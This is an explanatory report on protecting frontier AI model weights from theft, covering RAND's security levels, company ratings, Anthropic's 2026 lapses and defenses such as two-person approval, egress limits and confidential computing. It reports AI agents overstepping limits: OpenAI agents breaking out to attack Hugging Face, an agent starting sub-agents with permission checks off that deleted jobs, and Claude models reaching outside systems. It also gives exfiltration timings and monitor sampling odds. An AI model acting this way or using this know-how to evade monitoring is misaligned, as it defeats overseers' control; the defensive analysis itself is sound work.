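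The tenfold compression in the example above is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from a model roughly a thousand times smaller than a frontier one. The comparison with the weights themselves suggests that bigger models may be easier to compress, which would make them harder to protect. But if a company already stores its model at a quarter of its original size, compressing the original 14-fold produces a file only 3.5 times smaller than the stored one.

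Brown and colleagues imagined an attack on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights, to show how compression could help a thief. The thief already has access to the unencrypted weights on the server. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief hides pieces of the file in ordinary answers to up to 200,000 fake customers, using up to a tenth of each answer. At those upper limits and with 32-fold compression, their formula gives the following times to steal the weights.

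| What an average customer receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of data a service sends out affects the time needed to steal a model more than the degree of compression does. A service that sends video has so much outgoing data that a thief could hide almost anything in it, while a text service would take half a year to leak even a heavily compressed model. A company can therefore make theft much slower by keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and generating sound and pictures elsewhere. The estimates also understate the difficulty of the theft, because running 200,000 fake accounts without attracting attention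 would be hard, and compressing the weights on the company's own servers uses computing power that someone might notice.

The study also tests three defenses. One trains the model to make its weights harder to compress, but they became only 3% to 10% harder. Another keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The study found that a thief could undo the rearrangement mathematically and recover a single layer quickly, although recovering a whole model this way looked much harder.

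The third defense, a forensic watermark, hides a signature in the weights that records where and when the company deployed that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training. Brown and colleagues consider it the most promising of the three because it takes little compute and is reliable, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark helps the company trace a stolen model that turns up in public, but it can't stop the theft, and a spy agency would take care to keep the model out of public view.

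### AI agents as insiders

AI companies now give AI agents access to their code and internal tools. Like RAND's human insiders, an agent with a work account starts out past many of the defenses meant for strangers. The closest match among RAND's 38 methods is using text to trick a model into running harmful commands. That method already scored 3 for professional individuals in 2024, when agents could do much less.

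An AI agent could become a threat in two ways. An outsider might manipulate it, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads, or it might exceed its limits on its own because doing so helps it complete a task. Background checks and the threat of prison deter some human insiders but have no obvious equivalent for agents. A weakness in one agent is also likely to exist in every other copy of the same model.

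Companies have some advantages with agents that they lack with employees. They can record every command an agent gives, withdraw its access instantly, and run it through thousands of tests before trusting it. An agent can also run on a set of weights without having access to the file, because the server loads the weights while the agent's commands can run on a separate machine that has no permission to read them. That separation holds only as long as the agent can't break out of its assigned environment.

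OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. They didn't steal their own weights, and the incident doesn't show that they could have, since a company's weight servers should be much harder to reach than its test environment. But it does show that agents can get into systems far outside their limits, including those of another company with its own defenses.

This is a good reason to treat a capable agent as a possible insider even if nobody believes it has bad intentions. The same precautions work whether the agent is hijacked, careless or pursuing its own goal. It should have access only to what its task requires, and no agent should be able to approve its own request to read the weights.

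### What the public record can tell us

As of December 2025, no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed. The best-known cases of 2026, the alleged Chinese distillation and the attack on Hugging Face, were not thefts of this kind.

Two earlier leaks did involve weights. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its Llama model, and within days copies were circulating online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required an elaborate break-in, because both companies had already shared the files with outsiders. RAND's count of leaks is based on these two cases.

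The lack of reported thefts of closed models is not reassuring, because thefts often stay secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. For example, the CIA and its German partners read other countries' messages through Crypto AG's machines for decades before the public learned that they owned the company.

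The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose you thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen one, and that one in five such thefts would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower your estimate only to about 26%. If four in five thefts became public, your estimate should fall to about 8%. Both disclosure rates are invented, but the lower one seems closer to the truth for a state's best operations.

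A criminal gang that stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, and any of these would be hard to keep quiet. The lack of public reports of such a theft is therefore some evidence that ordinary criminals haven't yet stolen a leading closed model, but very little evidence that no state has.

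## The five security levels and where the companies stand

Theft of model weights may go undetected, so the best evidence of how safe a company's weights are is the strength of its defenses. RAND grades these defenses on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds | Independent layers |
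|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic hygiene, such as regular updates and a second login step besides the password | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Comprehensive good practice, with weights only on monitored servers and regular outside reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Protection from people who already have access, with few people allowed near the weights and software that makes copying hard | Two |
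| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolation that hardware enforces, and a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Near-total isolation, on a network with no outside connection except where the model serves customers | Eight |

Much of SL1 comes with modern cloud services. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because homemade ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. SL2 doesn't need exotic technology either, but the company has to apply ordinary good practice everywhere. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

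At SL3 the company has to plan for an attacker who already has a working account, can exploit a previously unknown software flaw or knows the system better than its developers do. It therefore has to reduce the number of places where anyone can reach the weights. Its suppliers also need comparable security, and RAND includes the suppliers of air conditioners.

At SL4 the company stops relying on software at the most critical points. For instance, a physical device limits how fast data can leave, because an intruder could rewrite a program that did the same job. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do. Companies could not achieve SL5 when RAND published its study in 2024 because some of the equipment didn't exist, and RAND thought they would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could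 plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the strongest states' top-priority operations.

The layers are there because any single defense can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of getting through each one. Two layers would let the attacker through 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. They wouldn't be if one administrator's account could switch off all eight, because the attacker would then need only that account.

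### How RAND drew up the levels

RAND used the experts' scores for the 38 methods of attack to place each protection in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. For example, only states are likely to attempt an armed break-in, so protections against one belong in SL4 or above. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds to account for how the protections work together.

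The lists cover five settings: training, research, the company's own use of the model, service to customers over the internet, and copies that run on another organization's machines. RAND describes the lists as minimum requirements, but "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company may reach the same goal by other means.

Many cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organization define its own needs. RAND chose fixed levels because the public has a stake in how well these companies defend themselves, and outsiders can't compare companies that each use a different standard. With fixed levels, though, a company may concentrate on the listed measures and neglect dangers specific to its own systems.

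The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly higher or lower requirements, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

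They agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones provide most of the protection. This makes partial compliance hard to grade. If a company has adopted nine-tenths of the SL3 measures, nobody can say with confidence how much of the protection it has, because the missing measures could be the most important ones.

### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

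Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Her view supports the unnamed sources, but it shouldn't count as fully independent evidence because she may have drawn on the same assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more" and should be required to.

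ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security on which government and industry must work together. OpenAI replied that it gives high priority to securing its models and protects them with several layers of defense, some of which use AI. In ProtoThema's summary, neither company disputes the rating.

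The ratings estimate how well the companies could resist an attack. They are not evidence that anyone has stolen a model, as newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* article also points out.

SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company just below SL3 falls short in defending against them. Most of the coverage concentrated on Chinese state hackers and took the ratings to mean that the companies could withstand ordinary criminals, which is a fair reading of SL3 but not of a rating just below it. Weak defenses against insiders also matter for espionage, since a state can recruit an employee.

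### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, on August 14, 2026. It covers events up to July 15 and includes an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

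Anthropic calls these protections "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3), a level on its own scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The two standards treat insiders differently. At first, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. On May 14, 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. SL3 has no such exclusion, although its main example of an insider is a disgruntled employee, whom ASL-3 may also cover. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3, which fits the Financial Times account well.

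The Risk Report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers can't tell how much of the company each control covers or which ones have known weaknesses.

Anthropic also gives reasons to expect that protecting model weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing power from several suppliers, and some of their facilities are less secure than others. Models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are improving. When Anthropic checks customers more strictly or makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

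Anthropic's security goals exceed its current protection. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, reports that the company recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, which it aims to complete by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that Anthropic's weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3" in August.

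The models behind these defenses keep getting stronger. The Risk Report revealed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. A thief could target these unreleased models as well as the ones customers can already use.

Less is public about OpenAI. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article from July 2025, describes security measures the company tightened after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. OpenAI kept much of its technology on offline systems, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved. Employees working on o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

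Some of these measures go beyond SL2, and the isolated systems resemble parts of SL4. But the copies of a model that answer customers need an outside connection, so isolated systems can protect only part of what OpenAI has to guard. The reports of these measures come from sources inside the company and are more than a year old. OpenAI has since imposed new security requirements on internal use of Astra, but a list of measures isn't enough to establish which security level the company meets.

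### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The Financial Times ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's recommended levels, from 2+ to 4, are targets for protecting a model, not a certification of what Google has achieved.

For Meta and xAI, the public record consists mainly of safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found weight-security provisions in 11 policies. A promise to secure weights is useful because outsiders can hold the company to it, but it provides no evidence about how the company runs its servers.

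No public rating on the RAND scale appears to exist for the leading Chinese developers. Weight security still matters for the models they keep private or haven't yet released, though not for models such as DeepSeek's V3, whose weights are already public. Anthropic's claim that no frontier developer can stop the most sophisticated attackers would include these companies, but that part of the claim is an informed guess because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems.

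### The lapses at Anthropic in 2026

In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and AI training startup, to find where the model was running. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

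The August Risk Report describes a similar case from the same month. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The two accounts may describe the same event, but they differ on how the group got in.

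Nobody took any weights in the case Anthropic describes. The key let the contractors send requests to Mythos Preview, as a customer would, but didn't give them access to the weights, so the incident doesn't show that a thief could have copied the model. It does reveal a weakness among Anthropic's suppliers. At SL3, their security should match the company's own. The outside tip is also a bad sign, because a company that aims to stop insiders has to notice by itself when people exceed their legitimate access.

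The second lapse lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the outside workers who help train and test its models. About 50,000 of these workers had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of what they would have flagged.

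Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This was a failure of safeguards on a served model, and the weights could have been secure throughout. It still matters for the security level because it shows that an important control can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, and that a company's sincere description of its own defenses can be wrong. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, overlooked these platforms and rated the biological risk "very low". The company has since changed that rating to "low" and says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

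The third incident is more relevant to SL3. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out through the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

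From SL2 upward, RAND expects a company to log all sensitive interactions with its weights. Anthropic hasn't said that these machines held weights, so the incident doesn't prove that Anthropic failed this requirement. But an agent with broad permissions and no record of its actions is the kind of insider threat that SL3 should guard against. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines.

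Anthropic's models also reached real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in three incidents disclosed on July 30, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a fourth incident, which AISI reported on August 4, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

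The AISI case doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights. In the other three, nobody had verified a boundary that was supposed to keep a model off the internet. Weight security depends on the same kind of boundary, though the ones around Anthropic's weights may be far stronger. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A full answer would help outsiders judge how close an agent that escaped its limits could get to the weights.

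These lapses don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. Most are public because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in the same summer. Ranking companies by their number of known failures would favor those that do the least to find failures or disclose the fewest.

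### Why outsiders can't read off a level

Part of the difficulty is that companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a full account of their defenses and weaknesses would help thieves. But the details a company has to hide are often the ones that determine its security level, as with Anthropic's six redacted caveats.

A company's security level also depends on its least protected copy of the model weights, which may be on a research cluster that most employees have never heard of. Each new data center can add another copy.

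A company's security level can also fall even if the company changes nothing. RAND listed the measures for each level in 2024, based on that year's attackers. An attacker with the same budget can now use models that find zero-days, so the SL3 measures of 2024 may no longer stop a syndicate in 2026. An SL3 rating could therefore mean either that a company has adopted the listed measures or that it can stop today's syndicates. It is unclear from the accounts of the Financial Times ratings which meaning applies.

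### What an independent assessment would have to test

An assessor would first need a complete inventory of the weights in all five settings, including unreleased models, backups and copies at cloud suppliers. The inventory should not come from the company alone. Anthropic left its contractor platforms out of its first Risk Report because it hadn't thought of them as a source of risk, and an assessor who relied on Anthropic's account would have missed them too.

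Then someone has to try to steal the weights. RAND already calls for this at SL3, using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. The team should also act as an insider, starting with an ordinary researcher's account, a contractor's key or an AI agent's permissions. At SL4, RAND adds repeated attempts to get the weights out, both automated and manual. The team could test this with a dummy file of the same size, without endangering the real weights.

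The assessor would also have to check whether the layers are independent, by disabling one and attacking the next. The company's security staff shouldn't know when the test will happen, since it is meant to measure whether they notice and how fast they respond. In early 2026, a METR staff member did a narrower exercise at Anthropic, spending three weeks trying to defeat its monitoring of internal AI use, and found several new weaknesses. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, though Zvi points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds.

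Even a thorough test gives limited certainty. If a team makes five independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 straight failures. These limits also apply only to attackers like the test team. No commercial team has a state's stock of zero-days or its ability to place an agent on a company's staff, so assessing SL4 or SL5 would require people with access to classified knowledge of what states can do. Rosen has called for the companies to get such help from the US government.

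AI companies can give outside reviewers confidential access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had redacted from its February Risk Report. METR's review concerned automated research and didn't test security, but a security assessor could work under similar terms and publish a rating without the sensitive details.

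Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report, but had not requested one for the August report. In December, on the day the Financial Times published the ratings, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI companies' internal systems to assess both the models and the safety measures. If that access included the servers that hold the weights, evaluators could check the SL3 claim directly.

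## Weight protections that can be finished within a year

A company just below SL3 can get there without inventing much. Most of the eight measures that RAND called urgent in 2024 are in its benchmarks for SL2 or SL3, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, and regular test attacks by an outside team. The exception is confidential computing, which RAND lists only at SL4, with the note "when available".

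### A complete plan and fewer copies

A security plan lists who might want the weights and how each attacker could get them, then assigns a defense to each route. Writing one takes senior engineers' time but barely disrupts research. The plan doesn't stop any attack by itself, and anything it leaves out stays undefended.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report sorts attacks into six categories: compromised staff devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and data exfiltration. None specifically covers bribing, blackmailing or recruiting employees, a category in which RAND lists five methods. Anthropic's plan excludes attacks by states, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that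 process weights or can request temporary access. A disgruntled engineer who works with the weights therefore falls outside the plan, although SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees.

A company has to defend every copy of its weights. To have fewer to defend, it searches its training clusters, research machines and backups, deletes unneeded copies and moves the rest to a few monitored servers. This stops a thief who is looking for a forgotten copy. RAND calls this step a prerequisite for many other controls, since strict rules on one server achieve little if the same file sits unprotected on another.

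Restricting where weights can be stored is inconvenient for researchers, who soon save new copies wherever they are working unless software prevents it. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy settings to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside an approved area. That should prevent careless copying, but an administrator who can change the settings could get around it. Every data center that runs the model also needs a copy, which limits how far a company can reduce the number.

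### Approval by two people

An attacker could bribe, trick or hack anyone who has access to the weights. A company can start by revoking access for anyone who hasn't used it for months, which costs almost nothing. Further cuts affect people who do use their access, so the company also has to control how they use it.

Suppose an engineer needs to move a new model to another cluster. She tells the access system which file she needs, why, and for how long. The system sends her request to a second authorized employee, who checks it against the planned work. Both confirm their identity with a hardware key, a small device that won't work on a fake login page. The system then issues a credential for that one file, records both names, and cancels the credential when the time is up.

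Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for weights. Systems that hold weights accept sign-ins only from devices the company manages, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour. Credentials, including stolen ones, work only from approved network locations.

Together these controls stop a lone insider and most outsiders who have stolen one employee's login. They also delay work, especially when something breaks at night and the only approver is asleep. A company can reduce the delay by keeping approvers on call, but it shouldn't let engineers approve their own requests.

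The rule fails if approvers stop reading the requests. Anthropic has seen this happen with employees who review its coding agent's commands before they run. These reviewers are easy to fool, according to the February report, because nearly every command they see is harmless. Someone who approves ten routine weight requests a day will likewise be tempted to approve the next without checking it.

Collusion is another weakness, but assigning approvers at random makes it much harder. If a spy agency has recruited two of a company's 50 authorized employees, and employees can choose who approves their requests, the two can approve each other's. If the system instead picks an approver at random from the other 49 employees, the accomplice has only a 1 in 49 chance of getting the request, and otherwise an honest colleague sees it.

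### Using weights without holding the file

Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use the model but make the weights hard to copy. A researcher can send prompts, start a training run or request a measurement, and a small program next to the weights returns only the result. At SL3, RAND wants that program to offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible, because every extra function could contain a flaw that exposes the weights. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview in April 2026 had only a key to an interface, which let them use the model but not copy its weights.

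Interfaces hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings or write new training code, because someone has to add any unusual measurement to the interface before they can use it. A company will be tempted to let them run any code they like with direct access to the weights, and such code can copy the file. An interface that returns detailed internal values can also reveal too much to anyone who queries it often enough. Limiting the number of requests per account, another SL3 measure, slows this down.

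### Watching insiders, including AI agents

An insider-threat program combines background checks, training, a way to report concerns and monitoring of sensitive work. RAND also recommends honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weights file that no employee has a reason to open. Opening the file sets off an alarm, whether the person is an employee recruited by an attacker or an outsider using an employee's account. The program can put off applicants and make colleagues suspicious of one another. It is also likely to miss a patient insider who never does anything outside their job.

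AI agents need similar monitoring, but they produce far too much work for people to read. In February, a supervising model at Anthropic checked at least 10% of the company's coding agent's code edits and commands for over 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks designed to be subtle, but that rate doesn't apply to attacks in the work it didn't check.

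By August the monitoring had changed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checked a quarter of the consequential actions taken through its common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If requests are sampled independently at the lower rate, an agent can make about 350 before there is an even chance that at least one is checked. Sampling at that rate is enough to learn how agents usually behave, but it could easily miss a single theft. The checks also happen after the requests, so they can't stop a transfer in progress.

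Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, includes moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. Those records would be extremely useful to a spy, so they will need strong protection too.

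### Layers and outside attacks

SL3 requires two independent layers of defense. Two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data work well together because an attacker who deceives the approver still has to move terabytes without being noticed. They stay independent only if no single administrator controls both. Keeping them separate adds systems to maintain and ways for ordinary work to be disrupted.

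An outside team that tries to steal the weights can find weaknesses that the layers of security share. The company then has to fix whatever the team finds, which may take longer than the test. The test is of little use if the company puts its contractors, data centers or staff off limits.

Anthropic has described in some detail how outside testers attacked its classifiers and its monitoring of AI agents. These tests are valuable, but they don't show outsiders whether a good team could copy the weights.

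### How a software egress limit works

All traffic leaving the servers that hold weights passes through a gateway, which forwards permitted data and drops the rest. The company limits how much data each service can send, based on its normal use. When a service exceeds its limit, the gateway slows or blocks it and alerts the security team.

A text service needs only a small allowance for outgoing data. A token takes up about four bytes as text, so servers that produce 100,000 tokens per second send out only 400 kilobytes of text per second, or 3.2 megabits. Formatting and encryption may multiply this several times, but it is still tiny compared with a file of several terabytes. A tight limit can therefore extend a theft from hours to months, unless the thief can compress the file heavily.

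The limit gets in the way of legitimate large transfers, such as researchers moving training data or engineers sending a finished model to a new data center. The company needs a fast route for approved transfers, and that route becomes an obvious target for attackers. It makes sense to require two people to open the route and to have it close automatically afterwards.

The company also needs a single limit on the combined data leaving through all its exits. With a separate limit at each of 20 exits, a thief could split the file between them and finish in a twentieth of the time. An insider who can connect a drive to the server bypasses the gateway. Because the limit is set in software, an intruder who takes over the gateway can raise it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits at the network level, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

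### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. To run the model, though, a server has to decrypt them, and whoever controls the server can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the memory encrypted as well, and it withholds the key until the machine has proved what software it is running:

1. The company puts an encrypted copy of the weights on the server and keeps the key in a separate key service.
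2. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the software at all.
3. The key service sends the processor a random number. The processor signs this number and the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The key service confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on the company's list of approved software.
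5. If both checks succeed, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that processor can open. The weights then exist in readable form only inside it.

AI models do most of their calculations on specialized chips, so those chips have to pass similar checks, and the connections between them need encryption too.

This protects the weights from a cloud provider's administrators, from an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, and from anyone who steals the disk. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw, or if an insider gets a malicious program onto the approved list. Changes to the list therefore also need two-person approval.

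This protection creates extra work for engineers. Every software update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to approve the new one, and the usual debugging tools can't read the protected memory. Software that serves customers can fit this routine because it changes on a schedule, but the routine is harder to follow for research code, which may change many times a day.

Confidential computing has improved since 2024, when RAND judged it not ready for production. Nvidia built it into the H100 chip, and cloud companies rent out machines that use it. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a whole rack of 72 chips, which matters because a frontier model is too large for one chip. But a developer that also uses older machines, or chips from Google and Amazon, needs equivalent protection for each of them.

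In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a signing key can forge the proof in step 3, including the proof that an Nvidia chip is running in protected mode, and the key service may then release the key to the weights. The attack requires physical access to a server, which chipmakers generally don't intend the technology to withstand. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against remote intruders than against a bribed technician, and it can't replace guards and locked racks.

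Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap's earlier versions, suggests that full adoption is still far off. In February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development, but it chose other projects. A developer that already has suitable chips could probably protect some of its customer-facing servers this way within a year. Covering training and research as well would take longer.

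### Starting with the riskiest internal models

If a company can't protect everything at once, *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internally deployed models that are more dangerous than the company's best public one.

The company would begin with an inventory of its models, including altered versions of public ones. Some internal models have no trained refusals, because testers want to see everything the model can do. Others are "model organisms", which researchers have trained to cheat or deceive in order to study the behavior. Developers also train versions with extra skill in hacking or biology, sometimes to find out how much harm a thief could do with the model.

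An automated triage would then assess what each model can do, which company systems it can reach, and how it differs from the version it came from. It would also assess what could happen if someone stole the model, an outsider took control of it, or it turned against the company on its own. Risky models would go on to full testing. The essay allows for using AI in the triage but warns that models might collude.

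Finally, models that pose extra risk would get stricter security by default. Under the essay's proposal, this security should withstand at least OC4, the standard operations of leading state hackers.

The inventory and triage could be ready well within a year. Anthropic published a basic inventory in February, in which it grouped its models by type and said that no internal model was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data. Developers therefore need to update an inventory whenever a new model comes into use, not just when the next report is due.

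Security against OC4 can't be finished within a year, because much of SL4 takes several years. A company could still apply all its SL3 measures to these models first and add the parts of SL4 that need no new hardware. Anthropic already has one of those parts, a rule that employees' devices can run only software the company has approved in advance.

The proposal may give too much weight to missing refusals when the threat is theft. A thief can remove refusals from a stolen model with little effort, so a version without them is only slightly more useful to steal than the original. Missing refusals matter more when an employee misuses the model or an outsider takes control of it inside the company. For theft, the triage should depend mainly on how capable the model is. But staff and agents use the most capable models all day, so a strict default would disrupt the most work where it is most needed,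 while a model organism with five users is much easier to lock away.

OpenAI accepts part of the idea. It requires extra safeguards during development for models at or near Critical, and it acted on this rule when it paused some internal uses of Astra in August 2026. The essay, written before the pause, argues that the rule misses dangerous models below Critical and models that nobody tests, and that OpenAI is vague about what the extra safeguards would be.

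### The record since May 2024

RAND's one-year window ended on May 30, 2025. That month, Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect. Its report on them describes egress limits, two-party authorization, and controls on code changes and on the software that staff devices can run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the ASL-3 standard as a whole "did prove feasible".

This is the best evidence for RAND's claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had published the policy behind these protections in September 2023, so it had more than a year to prepare. It also made the standard easier to meet by excluding more insiders from it in the same month.

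OpenAI described its research systems in June 2024, days after RAND's study appeared. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held weights, and the systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. In 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter measures, such as offline systems and fingerprint scanners. Much less is public about the other measures on RAND's list.

| RAND's urgent measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
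|---|---|---|
| Plan for all attackers | Partial: excludes states and people who can get access to weights | Unclear |
| Fewer, centralized copies | Partial: restricts where staff can store weights | Partial: keeps some technology offline |
| Fewer authorized people | Partial: second person must approve, total unpublished | Partial: several people must approve, total unpublished |
| Interfaces that prevent copying | Partial: full version considered in 2026, not chosen | Unclear |
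| Insider-threat program | Partial: monitoring has gaps | Partial: limits who may discuss secret projects |
| Independent layers | Claimed, independence unproven | Claimed, independence unproven |
| Outside attack tests | Partial: best-known tests did not target weights | Unclear |
| Confidential computing | No sign of full adoption | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that too little is public to judge, so the company may have done the work. But two and a half years after RAND published the list, neither company has shown that it finished everything on it.

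In February 2026, Anthropic considered seven projects for its "moonshot" security research. Three closely resembled measures on RAND's urgent list: the study of confidential computing, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a pilot in which everyone would use models through an interface, without access to the raw weights. Anthropic selected none of the three. It may be working on less ambitious versions elsewhere, but it evidently treated these measures as long-range research, although RAND had hoped to see them finished in 2025.

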